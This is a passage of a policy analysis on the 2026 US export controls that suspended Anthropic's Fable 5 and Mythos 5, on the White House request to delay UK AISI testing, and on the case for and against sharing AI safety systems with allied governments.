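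At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the letter, signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce did not officially publish the letter. Outsiders know its wording largely through Bloomberg, which Rasser credits with reporting the contents.

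Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. More notice might not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many people use a model through other software, such as a sales tool or a coding program. A Canadian employee of a US firm could therefore be using Fable without knowing it, and Anthropic might see only the firm's account.

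Press reports said that Washington had refused to exempt Britain. The British government denied that it had asked for an exemption.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. In principle a British engineer at an approved American power company could now use the model again, but a British government agency still could not.

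Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on the next day, so accounts give two dates for its return. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic had also made promises to the government, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the main ones:

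- Designated US agencies get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They also get the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and shares the new safeguards it builds in response.
- The company provides staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic describes some of this as a continuation of earlier work, so not all of it resulted from the letter. An ally would want something close to this for itself, but few allies could offer a developer anything as valuable as the end of a worldwide ban.

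After the licence requirement for Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic still offered the system only to US organisations while it coordinated with the government on adding foreign partners from Project Glasswing. By then Anthropic was relying on the government's informal agreement.

In a similar case the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. OpenAI also reportedly let the government approve certain customers, according to the National Law Review article. No formal letter to OpenAI has been made public.

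### The lawsuit and the rule that followed

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its development team in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the company's claim that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws.

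Once Fable was back, Legion had little left to win. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case. Commerce therefore never had to defend its reading of the law to a judge, and it could try the same reading again. A future challenger would also have little left to win if the government withdrew its order within a few weeks.

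BIS did remove its control on exporting model weights later in the year. In January 2025 the Biden administration had required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with a presumption against granting one outside a short list of allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the requirement but left the text in place. The removal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule that otherwise concerns access to advanced chips and computing power (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

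Copying a model's weights to a computer in London is plainly an export, but BIS no longer has a licence rule specifically for it. Yet in June Commerce stopped people abroad from using a model over a network, even though providing that access may not be an export at all.

BIS could clarify its position without waiting for Congress. The Mondaq article suggests that it might identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a category reserved for newly restricted items. Developers and allies would then at least know in advance which models were likely to raise concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that national security concerns lay behind the June limits. Judging by the headline of MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, he saw them as leading to more general standards.

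### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. Its announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the institute's lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, the letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

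A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

The evidence for this comes from three anonymous sources. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as carried in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. These sources, including an official from each government, are reasonably good evidence that somebody made the request, but weaker evidence about its exact terms, such as how long a US review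 could take. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company declined to comment, so it isn't certain that the request was the reason AISI missed Mythos 5.1.

The senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard for outsiders to check. AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and de Zoete wrote in the letter that AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. These tests could fit the official's account if US testers went first each time.

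Going second could still leave AISI with little or no time to test a model before its release. If a developer allows four weeks for outside testing and the US review takes three, AISI has one week left. If the US review takes all four, AISI must either test the model after its public release or persuade the developer to delay.

The policy seems to have lasted only a few weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters relayed the report but had no response from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

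The British evidence is firmer. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said on the record in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he didn't list all the models, and the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that he was confident testing would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

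### What a developer can share now

The table shows how these rules apply to a close ally as of December 2026. A lawyer would have to check any particular case.

| What the ally receives | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence? | Does informal consent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings, tools or weights | No | No | Rarely |
| Private testing tools, filter code or technical safety documents | Yes, if they contain software or technology | Usually not, though cyber-intrusion, encryption and military items need checking | Sometimes |
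| Access for the ally's testers to an unreleased model | Disputed | None publicly known | Yes, especially with safeguards reduced |
| Hosted deployment | Disputed | None publicly known | Yes, for the most capable cyber models |
| Local deployment with a private copy of the weights | Yes | No rule specific to weights, but other controls may apply | Almost certainly |

A developer can publish its evaluations, vetting rules and incident reports today without permission. It can probably also send an allied institute an ordinary testing tool in private. It needs a licence, or an exception that covers the case, if the item is on a control list or if the Commerce Department has sent the developer a letter imposing a licence requirement. The State Department's rules apply if the developer is helping the ally use a weapon.

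The sharing most informative to the security officer depends on the government's goodwill. An American developer could ignore a White House request, but after June it would know that Commerce might send a letter on a Friday evening stopping its sales to every foreign customer. It may also want government contracts, or a place in the administration's AI export programme, which offers faster licence reviews and help with financing, as described in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Faster reviews don't help when there is no licence to apply for. If the developer has only received a phone call, it also has no decision to appeal, as it would if it had been refused a licence.

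Allied agencies can reduce this risk a little through their contracts. Is-informed letters are private, so an agency can't look up whether one affects its supplier. But Nvidia and Anthropic both disclosed theirs, so a contract could require the developer to report any letter or official request that limits the ally's access, as far as the law allows. It could also require the developer to keep an older model available. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its other models kept working, and an agency that had already tested one could have switched to it that evening.

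## The case for sharing

Developers, members of Congress from both parties and academics have all argued for closer cooperation with allies on AI, though they don't all want to share the same thing. Together, their arguments make a case for sharing safety systems that has five premises.

1. Misuse crosses borders, so an ally with weak protection gives attackers a route to everyone else. This is an empirical claim.
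2. Few allies can build comparable safeguards soon. This is also empirical, and it could stop being true within a few years.
3. An ally that can inspect a system can trust it, and will report what goes wrong. How officials would react is an empirical question, but how much evidence ought to satisfy them is a judgement.
4. Allies that use common tools can compare their incidents. Engineers could test this, once somebody has judged which events count as incidents.
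5. If allies can't get American systems, they will turn to open-weight models, whose safeguards nobody can enforce. This is a prediction, so events could prove it wrong.

The conclusion is that developers should offer allied governments safety systems that those governments can inspect. Accepting it also requires judging that these gains outweigh the risk that a shared safeguard leaks or that an ally uses the system badly, so a cautious official could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

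### Who makes the argument

Developers mostly argue that defenders everywhere depend on each other. At the beginning of June 2026 Anthropic extended Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of its flaw-finding model, to organisations in 15 more countries. Until then it had supplied the model only to the American and British governments and about 50 companies and organisations, most of them American. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that, according to Anthropic, many of the new partners maintain code that governments and other organisations around the world rely on. A flaw in that code exposes American users too, so they benefit if the maintainers, wherever they live, find it before attackers do.

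OpenAI puts more emphasis on time. The title of its 2026 announcement, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, implies that defenders have a limited period in which to benefit from these tools. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point after the June shutdown, in a letter urging Washington to restore access. Its lead author, Alex Stamos of the start-up Corridor, described a race against adversaries to find and fix flaws, as quoted in *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

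These are reasons to give allied defenders a capable model, but not yet reasons to let them examine its safeguards. An agency could repair thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview without learning anything about how Anthropic's filters work.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, bases her case on the value of the alliances themselves. She told an Australian newspaper that the Trump administration should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She wants a unified Western "stack", or set of software tools, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which paraphrases the interview. She also thinks high standards bring the rest of the world along, provided the United States works with its allies. A Western stack could include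 a common safety system, but it could equally be a set of American products that allies buy.

Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said in November that AI without limits would be dangerous for the whole world. He compared it to the climate, which no country can deal with alone, and wanted to "bring our allies together", as reported in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. But he was asking for common rules, which companies in each country could follow with their own tools.

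In *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems* (2026), the analyst Jeffrey Kucik focuses more on competition. He argues that the United States and Europe need secure, compatible technology to compete with cheaper, less secure products from rivals. He worries that allies will adopt incompatible standards, duplicate each other's infrastructure and lose the advantages of scale. Much of this argument isn't specific to AI and would apply equally well to telephone networks. It gives allies a reason to use the same AI system, but is little help in judging whether that system's safeguards work.

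### How well the premises hold up

Attackers can exploit an ally in two ways. They can, for example, steal a login at an agency in Lisbon and use the agency's permissive model to attack a hospital in Ohio. This attack is possible only if the agency has the model, so it is a reason to put strong safeguards on shared models, but not a reason to share them. Attackers can also get in through software that the ally never repaired, and giving the ally's defenders a capable model could help prevent this.

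Neither route depends on the country being an ally. Fitzpatrick recognizes this and wants China to join the effort too. Anyone who favors sharing only with allies also has to argue that allies are more likely to keep the safeguards secret and report what they find. That seems reasonable for Britain, which has tested American models for years, but they would have to make the argument separately for each country.

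The claim that few allies could build comparable safeguards depends largely on the cost of the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an estimate that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. The data centre would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. The cumulative investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford.

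An ally can write its own vetting rules, keep its own logs, and run a relatively inexpensive filter on the text that goes into and comes out of someone else's model. But it can't build safeguards that work inside a model it doesn't have, so the case for sharing those is strong. The case is weaker for testing, because Britain already has AISI and Australia has announced its own institute.

The claim about trust assumes that inspection leads to trust and that trust leads to reporting, and there is little evidence for either step. Inspection leads to trust only if the inspectors like what they find, and METR and Redwood found several weaknesses at OpenAI in three weeks. Distrust could be the right response to a bad result, and an ally is better off knowing. The step from trust to reporting is more doubtful. An agency that has lost a login may want to hide the loss, because it is embarrassing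 and the developer might withdraw the permissive version of the model. A contract could solve part of this problem by requiring prompt reports and promising that the agency won't lose access just for reporting.

Kucik thinks the arrangement will last longer if allies see themselves as stakeholders rather than customers. He suggests bringing European firms into the consortia that sell the technology, along with joint investment and research. That kind of trust might make European governments more willing to buy, but it wouldn't show the security officer in Warsaw whether the filter works.

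Agencies in allied countries could compare their incident counts if they ran the same monitor with the same settings. When their monitors differ, one agency might report 40 incidents in a year and another four because the first counts every request its filter blocked, while the second counts only cases in which the model reached a system outside its assignment. Nobody can tell from these figures which agency had more trouble. With a shared monitor, an agency that logged a jailbreak could also warn the other the next day. But a common definition and log format would provide most of this benefit while each ally kept its own filter. Separate filters also have an advantage, since a jailbreak that gets past one may fail against another.

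### Would allies really turn to open-weight models?

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or run it without a filter, and the developer can't switch the model off. In July 2026 Chinese companies supplied practically all up-to-date open-weight language models, according to ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026). An ally that gave up on American suppliers might therefore end up with a Chinese model.

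Some evidence suggests that users switch to Chinese models. From February, Chinese models processed more than 30% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, up from an average of 11% over the previous year. But these companies had access to American models for most of that time, and price probably explains a lot of the change. One Chinese model came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a closely watched test at about a fifth of the cost. A cyber agency would also be more reluctant than a sales department to use Chinese software.

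Chinese open-weight models may also become harder to get. Officials in Beijing spent about a month in the early summer talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their models, including open-weight ones. The limits might apply only to future models.

An agency that did switch could still be careful, by putting its own filter and monitor around its copy of the model and punishing staff who bypassed them. The greater danger comes from everyone else who downloads the same weights, which they can do whatever the agency decides.

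This premise also concerns allies that can't get access to a model. NATO and ENISA accepted access to OpenAI's models even though OpenAI has not publicly explained how they could test the safeguards. The fear that allies will turn to open-weight models therefore gives a developer a good reason to sell them access, but much less reason to let them inspect anything.

European and British politicians treated the June shutdown as a warning about dependence on American technology, ASPI reported. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" framework for allied access the same month. The allies worried about losing the model overnight, which a right to inspect its filters would not have prevented.

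### The American AI Exports Program

An American safety system could reach an ally through a programme that the Commerce Department runs under an executive order of President Trump's. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine the things a foreign customer needs to use AI. Commerce accepted proposals from April to June 2026. As US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) and related notices explain, a package has five layers:

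- computer hardware designed for AI
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models and systems
- security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems
- applications for particular sectors or uses

If the US Department of Commerce approves a package, American officials promote it abroad as part of what the department calls a "menu", according to CyberScoop. The companies offering it may also get priority in export licensing and referrals to government lenders, but the department does not guarantee them a licence, financing or a contract.

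None of the five layers is safety testing or audit. The closest is security, which Kucik describes as protecting data and the model's integrity and meeting compliance requirements. Most of that concerns attacks on the system, but the security officer also wants to know what the system might do to other people, either on its own or if stolen. Going by the headings alone, a consortium could limit the security layer to encryption and access controls and never let her test whether the model stays within its assignment.

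She might do better through a second part of the programme. When a foreign government asks for bids on a project, US officials can help assemble a group of companies, and Kucik explains that the group has to supply only the layers the project needs. The government could write its own audit terms into the request: access for its testers, daily hashes of the safety log, and attestation of the filter. It might even ask for a monitoring system without a model. The ally would at least be proposing the terms, though companies could refuse to bid on them.

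### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other things AI depends on. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. Bean reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best-placed initiative of its kind. Pax Silica leaves out Canada, a Five Eyes member that would presumably be part of Trahan's Western stack.

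The United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Its text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered the US government to use that name for AI (The Tribune, *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*). The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, but they don't commit to testing models, auditing safeguards or reporting AI incidents.

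They define sensitive technologies broadly enough to include software and knowledge whose theft would help hostile governments. The code of a developer's filter could well qualify. Officials could cite the promise to protect such technologies together as a reason to share the code, or the danger of theft as a reason to keep it at home.

The signatories also differ from the allies already using OpenAI's tools. France, Germany, Poland, Ukraine and the European Union did not sign, although Qatar and the United Arab Emirates did. An arrangement limited to the signatories would leave out the officer in Warsaw.

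One of five proposed working groups would cover AI security and resilience, and it could take up safeguards. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups might deliver within six months. That might be enough time for ten governments to agree on a common form for reporting incidents, but agreeing on audits would probably take much longer.

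Pax Silica's money has other purposes. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into minerals, manufacturing and chip supply, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. A separate project, for up to $50 million, would use cryptography to verify cargo, starting in Panama, and could give shipping containers verifiable records before allied agencies' AI filters have them.

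### Belfield's joint project

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposed involving allies much earlier. Under his plan, the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together at facilities with extensive security controls. They would start with a pilot, invest more as they learned from it, bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than leaving the work to large technology companies or single states.

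Allied engineers in such a project could help build the safeguards and routinely see the training records, without having to persuade an American company to show them a finished system.

Belfield would also make access depend on oversight. Under a companion proposal, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. By contrast, signing the San Francisco Declaration does not commit a government to overseeing any models.

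The main difficulty is that Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, while part of the case for sharing is that allies need protection now. He also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if it didn't. The companies would also have to give up far more control than OpenAI did when it let in a few evaluators.

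### The argument without the sales

Most of the companies and officials who could share a safety system also want to sell the model it protects. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default". William Kimmitt, who is responsible for international trade at the US Department of Commerce, said in a department press release that the United States could stay ahead in AI only by exporting the technology to its allies. Kucik acknowledges that European governments may wonder whether the United States wants them to buy its technology and adjust their rules while receiving little of the profit.

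The premises don't depend on the developer's motive. A thief can misuse an ally's account whether or not OpenAI makes money from it, and an ally without a frontier model still can't build the safeguards inside one. But a commercial motive does affect what a developer offers. A developer concerned only with misuse would want allies to have tests, log formats and incident forms that work with any company's model, since an attack through a competitor's model does just as much damage. A developer that wants sales has more reason to offer safeguards that work only with its own model. The export packages go further by including safeguards in sales of American hardware and data systems.

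Allowing for the sales motive weakens the warning about open-weight models most, because any exporter can claim that its customers will otherwise buy something worse. The warning may still be true, but examples of allied agencies that switched after a refusal would make it more convincing. The claim about trust needs similar care because a seller benefits as soon as the ally feels reassured, even if the inspection was superficial.

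Payment does help with upkeep, since filters need retraining as new jailbreaks appear. A free filter that an ally received in January could be obsolete by summer unless the ally had staff to maintain it or a contract requiring the developer to do so.

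## Two cases against: the exporting government's and the ally's

A US official and a minister in an allied country can both oppose sharing a safety system but want different outcomes. The official wants to keep the system at home, at least for a while, and may object because it is good enough to be worth stealing. The minister doesn't mind the US offering it, but she would turn it down or use it only until her own country had built a replacement. However good the system is, she may object because someone in Washington can take it away.

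### Why the US government might withhold

US officials gave several reasons in 2026 for keeping AI models from allies, and they gave most of these reasons anonymously. They were talking about whole models with their safeguards attached, so some of the reasons apply only weakly to things a developer can share separately, such as test methods or filter code.

One reason is the risk of leaks. An unnamed Trump administration official told the New York Post in June that the controls were about "America making sure the technology is protected", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet. Each additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak. If each had a 1% chance each year of having its login stolen (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations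 and about 70% with 120. Those are roughly the sizes of Anthropic's Mythos programme before and after an expansion that the White House opposed in April. Adding a single careful ally to the original 50 would raise the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, so the official's main concern should be how many others will follow.

The harm from a leak also depends on what leaks. A developer can cancel a stolen login or retrain a filter that attackers have studied, but it can't recall a copy of the model's weights. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong argument against local deployment but a very weak one against sharing published findings.

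On the day Anthropic announced its limited release of Mythos, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which adds that the details remain unclear. This was the best-known leak of the year, but it doesn't show that allies are the problem, because most of the approved users at that time were American. An official who wanted to keep the model from Poland or Britain would need evidence about security in those countries. Britain has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises to protect sensitive technology, but a cautious official would probably also want to inspect British security directly.

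### Securing American systems first

In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI for a different reason. Mint reported that an unnamed senior official had told Politico the government wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners saw them. If a model can find thousands of software flaws, whoever gets it first can start repairing them before anyone else knows they exist.

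A head start is useful only if defenders can fix flaws before it ends. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that June's executive order asks developers to submit models for 30 days of testing before general release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. The British government says its central monitoring service has cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. An American agency that took eight days could fix a flaw found in the first week with about two weeks to spare, but one that took 50 days would still be exposed at general release.

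Many allied agencies run the same software as American ones, which complicates the argument. When a company patches a flaw that an American agency found, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to identify the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. A head start that protects American agencies could therefore leave an allied agency worse off for a few days, unless the Americans warned it in advance.

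A Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard described the same Politico report differently, saying the government wanted to ensure that the *models* were secure before sharing them. The two versions support different policies. If American networks are the concern, an ally should wait even if the model is safe. If the model may be unsafe, the Americans have a reason to let AISI test it early, because British testers might find a fault that they had missed. Both versions go back to Politico's anonymous official, so it's hard to know which the White House meant.

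### Limited computing power, and exemptions that spread

In April the White House also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of Mythos. The National Security Agency was already using the model. This concern also came from an unnamed official, who spoke to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web. It is a sensible reason to limit hosted deployment when capacity is short, but it has little bearing on a few weeks of testing by AISI and none on sharing an incident report.

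The shortage doesn't seem to have been decisive, since in early June Anthropic announced an even larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations. Allies could also help relieve the shortage. According to HeadTopics, Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, as a second location for the data centres that train its models.

Officials also argued that they couldn't exempt one ally from the June controls. The official who spoke to the New York Post called the idea "completely illogical", given what the controls were for. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays a Telegraph source who put Britain's chances of special treatment at zero, and reports that officials thought any relaxation was more likely to apply to everyone. (Britain denied having asked.)

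If Britain gets an exemption, Canada will soon ask for one, and France will want to know why it has to wait. A British company with an exemption may employ people from 40 countries. The programme could soon grow from 50 holders to 120, which would bring more risks.

But the US government has made similar exemptions before, for trusted American organisations in late June and for Britain and Australia in defence trade. An exemption isn't illogical, though it may be hard to confine.

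### How much the stated reasons explain

The June controls may have had little to do with allies. City AM cites reports that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, rather than to target Britain or Europe. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said on the record that the problem was serious but should be easy to resolve, and that it was up to Anthropic. If these accounts are right, allies lost access as a side effect of a dispute with one company, and the episode is poor evidence that Washington had judged its allies untrustworthy.

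Officials who spoke on the record tended to be less specific. White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected both the United States and its allies. He added that President Trump was committed to "America's technological dominance", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Trump said in an interview that "we are leading everybody by a lot", according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan.

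A government may withhold AI systems to stay dominant as well as to prevent leaks. An official who mainly wants to preserve an American lead might withhold a model even from an ally with perfect security. That official would have much less reason to withhold a safety test, unless it helped the ally build a competing model that customers trusted.

### What delay costs the ally

While an ally waits for a model, attackers can keep using whatever they already have. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to help find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, and many may have been minor. Even so, a country that received such a model three months late would leave some serious flaws open three months longer.

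The cybersecurity leaders who protested the June controls made a similar point. They wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous. But they also said that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws without being "uniquely good", and that professionals used several others every day. That weakens their case a little, because defenders lose less from a delay if the alternatives are nearly as good, though attackers also gain less from a leak.

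Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, makes a better argument about testing. It says excluding allies and their safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for an AI crisis and weakens the evidence everyone would need in one. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra supports this, since the simulated supply-chain attacks it found would matter to American users too. A US official could reply that she wants AISI to test second, not to be excluded. That is fair if the delay is short and AISI knows in advance when it will end.

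### The developer's worry about handing over control

A developer that hands over its system for an ally to run may be held responsible for problems it can no longer see or fix. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists managing potential liabilities as one reasonable argument for giving different users different levels of access.

For example, an allied agency might turn off the monitor to speed up an investigation, and one of its employees might then use the model to break into a bank. The logs would be on the agency's computers, so the developer couldn't prove that its monitor would have stopped the break-in. A contract can settle who pays the bank, but not what newspapers write or what the US Commerce Department does next. In June, a single reported way round Fable 5's safeguards led to Anthropic losing both of its newest models for two weeks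 or more, so a developer might reasonably fear the consequences at home of a failure abroad.

Developers also want to enforce their own limits on how their models are used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said publicly that he won't permit the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. An ally with a local copy could use it for either, and Anthropic might never find out. This is a good reason for a developer to prefer hosted deployment, but not to refuse all sharing.

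### Why an ally might decline

In early June, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access days later, when the US imposed its controls. It had done nothing wrong and had no way to appeal.

An ally could lose a safeguard while the model it protects is still running. This didn't happen when Anthropic turned off Mythos 5, because the model and its safeguards disappeared together. But the security officer in Warsaw might have put an American company's monitor around a Polish model. If Washington then made the company withdraw it, she would have to stop the model or run it without a monitor. An ally with its own models should therefore be especially careful about relying on foreign safeguards to protect them.

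Three leaders responded to this problem in different ways.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in Ireland on 14 June, just before the G7 summit in France, that nobody had done anything wrong in the shutdown, but that countries would be making a mistake if they didn't "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026). At the summit he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In banking, model risk is the danger of relying on a model that turns out to be wrong. Carney ran Canada's central bank during that crisis, when many banks had made similar mistakes about the same kinds of loans. His comparison works best as a warning against everyone depending on the same thing. Buying from two American companies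 would help if one of them failed, but the US government could still restrict both.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host of the summit, argued that the controls would hurt American companies because nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026). He called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. His prediction about sales looks too strong, since by November OpenAI was supplying NATO and a French national agency had access to its models.

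Narayan made his October remark about "the permanence of any outcome" when Bloomberg pressed him on whether any agreement with the United States would last. Even while announcing that AISI had access to the latest models, he wouldn't call that access permanent.

None of the three told his country to refuse American AI. Carney wanted more suppliers, Macron pleaded forcefully for access, and Narayan had just secured it. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, went further. He said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would face "digital colonization", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

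### Who decides what is harmful, and who can tell

An ally also has reasons to decline even if Washington promises never to withdraw anything. One is that the supplier decides which requests count as harmful. A Polish investigator may have a court's permission to break into a suspect's computer and still find that the model refuses to help. The supplier might also allow something that Polish law forbids. The US government has had the same problem. When Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use Claude in the ways it wanted, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a legal battle followed. An ally has less influence over an American company than the Pentagon does, and would probably have to accept the refusal.

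The other reason is loss of skill. If an agency's staff spend five years reading a supplier's dashboard, they may no longer be able to tell whether the supplier's filter has got worse, and new staff will never have learned how. The agency could then renew its contract every year only because nobody there knew what to compare the system with.

Britain has no major developer of its own, yet AISI has found faults in several American systems, which suggests that a country can develop this skill without building a frontier model. But its testers have to practise on current models. RUSI found that outside evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated, so an institute that misses a generation or two may fall behind. An ally that wants to keep its skill therefore has good reason to accept testing access, even if it chooses not to rely on the supplier's safeguards.

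### What allies plan to build

The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the US controls. It covers chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology. Britain's government told the House of Lords in June that it was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, according to Hansard.

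| Plan | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | €422 billion of total investment over ten years | The Commission had not confirmed the financing in June |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Already investing in companies |
| UK AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | Part of the £1.6 billion |
| Private investment in UK AI infrastructure | £1 billion | Separate from the government's money |
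| Mistral, France's leading AI developer | $3.5 billion | Reportedly in talks with investors in June |

Canada published a national AI strategy in the same month. According to Bracy, it promises alliances with like-minded countries so that Canadians have a choice of AI tools. In Britain, a group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

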